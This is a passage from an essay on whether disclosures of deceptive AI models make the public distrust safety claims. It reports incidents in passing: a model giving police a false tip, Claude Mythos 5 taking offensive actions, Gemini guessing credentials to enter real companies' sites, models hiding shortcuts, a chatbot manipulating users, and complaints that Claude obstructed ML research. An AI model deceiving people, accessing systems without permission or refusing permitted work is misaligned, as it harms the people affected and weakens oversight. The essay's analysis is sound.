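Political loyalty is another possible reason for disbelief. On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Some supporters might apply the word to any report of a misbehaving model, even when it describes a recorded event, such as a false tip to the police, rather than a forecast. Trump's signals were mixed. ABC News reports that he met AI leaders later that month and that they signed an agreement to police themselves, which he called "morally binding".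 In early October, majorities of both parties told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing too fast, so concern was not confined to one party. The poll did not test whether Trump's "hoax" remark had changed anyone's mind.

Finally, people may discount good news from a company that has admitted to deceptive models. In September, Anthropic assessed the earlier cybersecurity incidents and wrote that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. It also thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. But it also reported that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic published that transcript so that others could build on its analysis, which also gives sceptics evidence they can check themselves.

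A dispute in November illustrates how hard it is to reassure suspicious users. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reported complaints that Claude was working against people doing machine learning research. One complainant, Pietro Schirano, had built a tool that sent such work to other companies' models, and said Claude would admit to a mistake but not explain it. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about AI research when serving them to users, but said it had limited some AI research skills when training Claude Fable 5.2.

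The denial and the admission are compatible, but users can't easily tell which applies to a bad answer. The model may lack the skill, be too cautious or have made an error. The complaints are anecdotes, and they don't show that news of deceptive models caused the suspicion.

### How much doubt is reasonable

Some doubt about reassuring findings is justified even if the company is completely honest. Suppose that 80% of models are free of some fault. A developer with weak tests reports "no fault found" for 90% of the sound models and 60% of the faulty ones. After reading such a report, we should put the chance that the model is sound at

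(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.86

The report raises our confidence only from 80% to 86%. If stronger tests let through only 10% of the faulty models, the same report would raise it to 97%. A reader therefore loses little by ignoring the report unless the tests are strong. These figures are invented, but they show why a reader needs to know how good the tests are as well as whether the developer is honest.

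Outside checks can help the public judge developers' reports. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who once led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stosz found it "encouraging" that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed the incidents, and added that the disclosure underlined the need for independent, credible verification. He thus gave Anthropic credit for its honesty without relying on its conclusions.

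### Admitting a fault first

Research on self-disclosure suggests that admitting a fault could make a company more credible. Lawyers use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing damaging facts about their own side before the opponent can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested the tactic on mock jurors in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* and found that damaging facts did less harm when the side they concerned revealed them first. In *Stealing Thunder*, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people rated an organisation in a crisis as more credible if it broke the bad news itself than if somebody else did.

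If this applies to AI companies, reports of deceptive models might make readers more willing to believe the same company's reassurances. But the benefit depends on readers hearing the news from the company first. Anthropic told the police before it published its report, and the police then issued their own statement. People who read Landymore's article therefore learned about the tip from the police, the injured party, before Anthropic had explained it. Telling the police first was clearly right, even if Anthropic received less credit for candour as a result.

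Google is a clearer case of losing that advantage. According to Bot Mutiny, its Gemini model guessed credentials to enter three real companies' websites during a test in May 2026. Google disclosed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. The research on stealing thunder predicts that Google would lose more credibility than if it had come forward first, but nobody appears to have measured this.

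The benefit may also disappear if people see the admission as a tactic. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* that stealing thunder lost its advantage when the opposing lawyer told mock jurors that the tactic had been used on them. Commentators do something similar when they dismiss a company's disclosures as marketing. If they persuade the public, the company might get no credit for an honest report and would then have less reason to publish another.

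These experiments also measured how people judged the party making the admission. A juror may think more highly of a candid witness without being better at telling the witness's true statements from false ones. Admitting small faults can even help a dishonest company, because readers may then accept its silence about large ones.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see news of deceptive models and then measured whether they believed accurate safety claims. The closest study of AI risk messages, *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. Across three experiments, 10,800 people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits.

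The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more throughout. This doesn't show whether the headlines calibrated trust or produced blanket distrust, because greater concern is compatible with both and participants did not judge true and false safety claims. The headlines were also about AI in general, not about a company's admission that its own model had misbehaved.

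In the DISARM study, participants' general trust in AI assistants fell after they learned that one chatbot had manipulated them. This suggests that distrust may spread beyond the chatbot involved, but the study didn't test belief in safety information either.

Research on hazard warnings has measured what happens after false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. This is consistent with people no longer taking shelter after too many false alarms. The study was observational, so other differences between those places might explain part of the result.

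LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the rate of false alarms in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved decisions and made participants more willing to follow the advice.

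That last result suggests that developers should say how often a behaviour occurred and under what conditions. The two percentages Google gave, together with the mistake that preceded them, are more useful than "The model concealed shortcuts". But the comparison with weather is limited. People know by morning whether the roads froze, but a warning about deceptive models may never have a visible outcome. Unlike weather services, developers also have products to advertise. And these studies tested whether people heed later warnings, not whether they believe later reassurances.

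Researchers could test the effect of these reports directly by randomly assigning people to read a developer's report, a news story about it or an unrelated story. Participants would then judge a mix of true and false safety claims, some from the developer and some from an independent evaluator. Their answers would give d', which measures how well they tell true claims from false ones, and c, which measures their overall leaning toward accepting or rejecting claims. The main difficulty would be finding claims whose truth is settled, so researchers could start with simple factual ones, such as whether Claude's instructions ruled out submitting forms, before moving to broader claims about whether a model is safe.

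### Polls on concern and figures on use

Opinion polls show that Americans are worried about AI, but without such an experiment, they don't show how much warnings contribute to that worry. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of US adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

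Meanwhile, more people are using chatbots. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users in all by the end of September 2026. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in a year, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

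The Pew Research Center has asked Americans about both. The table combines its *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) and *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (2025) with its earlier surveys. A dash means that ChatGPT was not yet available or Pew had not yet asked about it.

| | More concerned than excited about AI | Have ever used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
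| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |

Concern jumped between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, then stayed level while use nearly doubled. This pattern would fit warnings that made people anxious in 2023 and have had no effect since, but the poll can't separate that explanation from others. ChatGPT reached the public just before the jump, and people may have become concerned because they tried it, read about cheating in schools or feared for their jobs. Leading AI researchers and executives also signed a public warning about extinction in the same period.

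People may have taken the warnings seriously and still used chatbots more, because chatbots became better and cheaper and companies built them into products that people already used. Without the warnings, use might have grown faster. Public concern may also cause warnings rather than result from them, because editors and politicians respond to what worries the public.

The polls and the user figures also describe different groups, since the polls cover American adults and the user figures cover the world. They describe different attitudes too. Someone may fear what AI will become and still reasonably trust today's chatbot to fix a spreadsheet. People also rely on systems they say they distrust, so weekly use is weak evidence that they believe the answers.

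These two polls cannot measure the effect of the October disclosures because both came before them. Quinnipiac conducted its poll in September, and AP-NORC published its results on 8 October, the day before Anthropic's report and five days before Google's. A later poll could record a change after the disclosures, but it would also reflect everything else people had heard about AI in the meantime.
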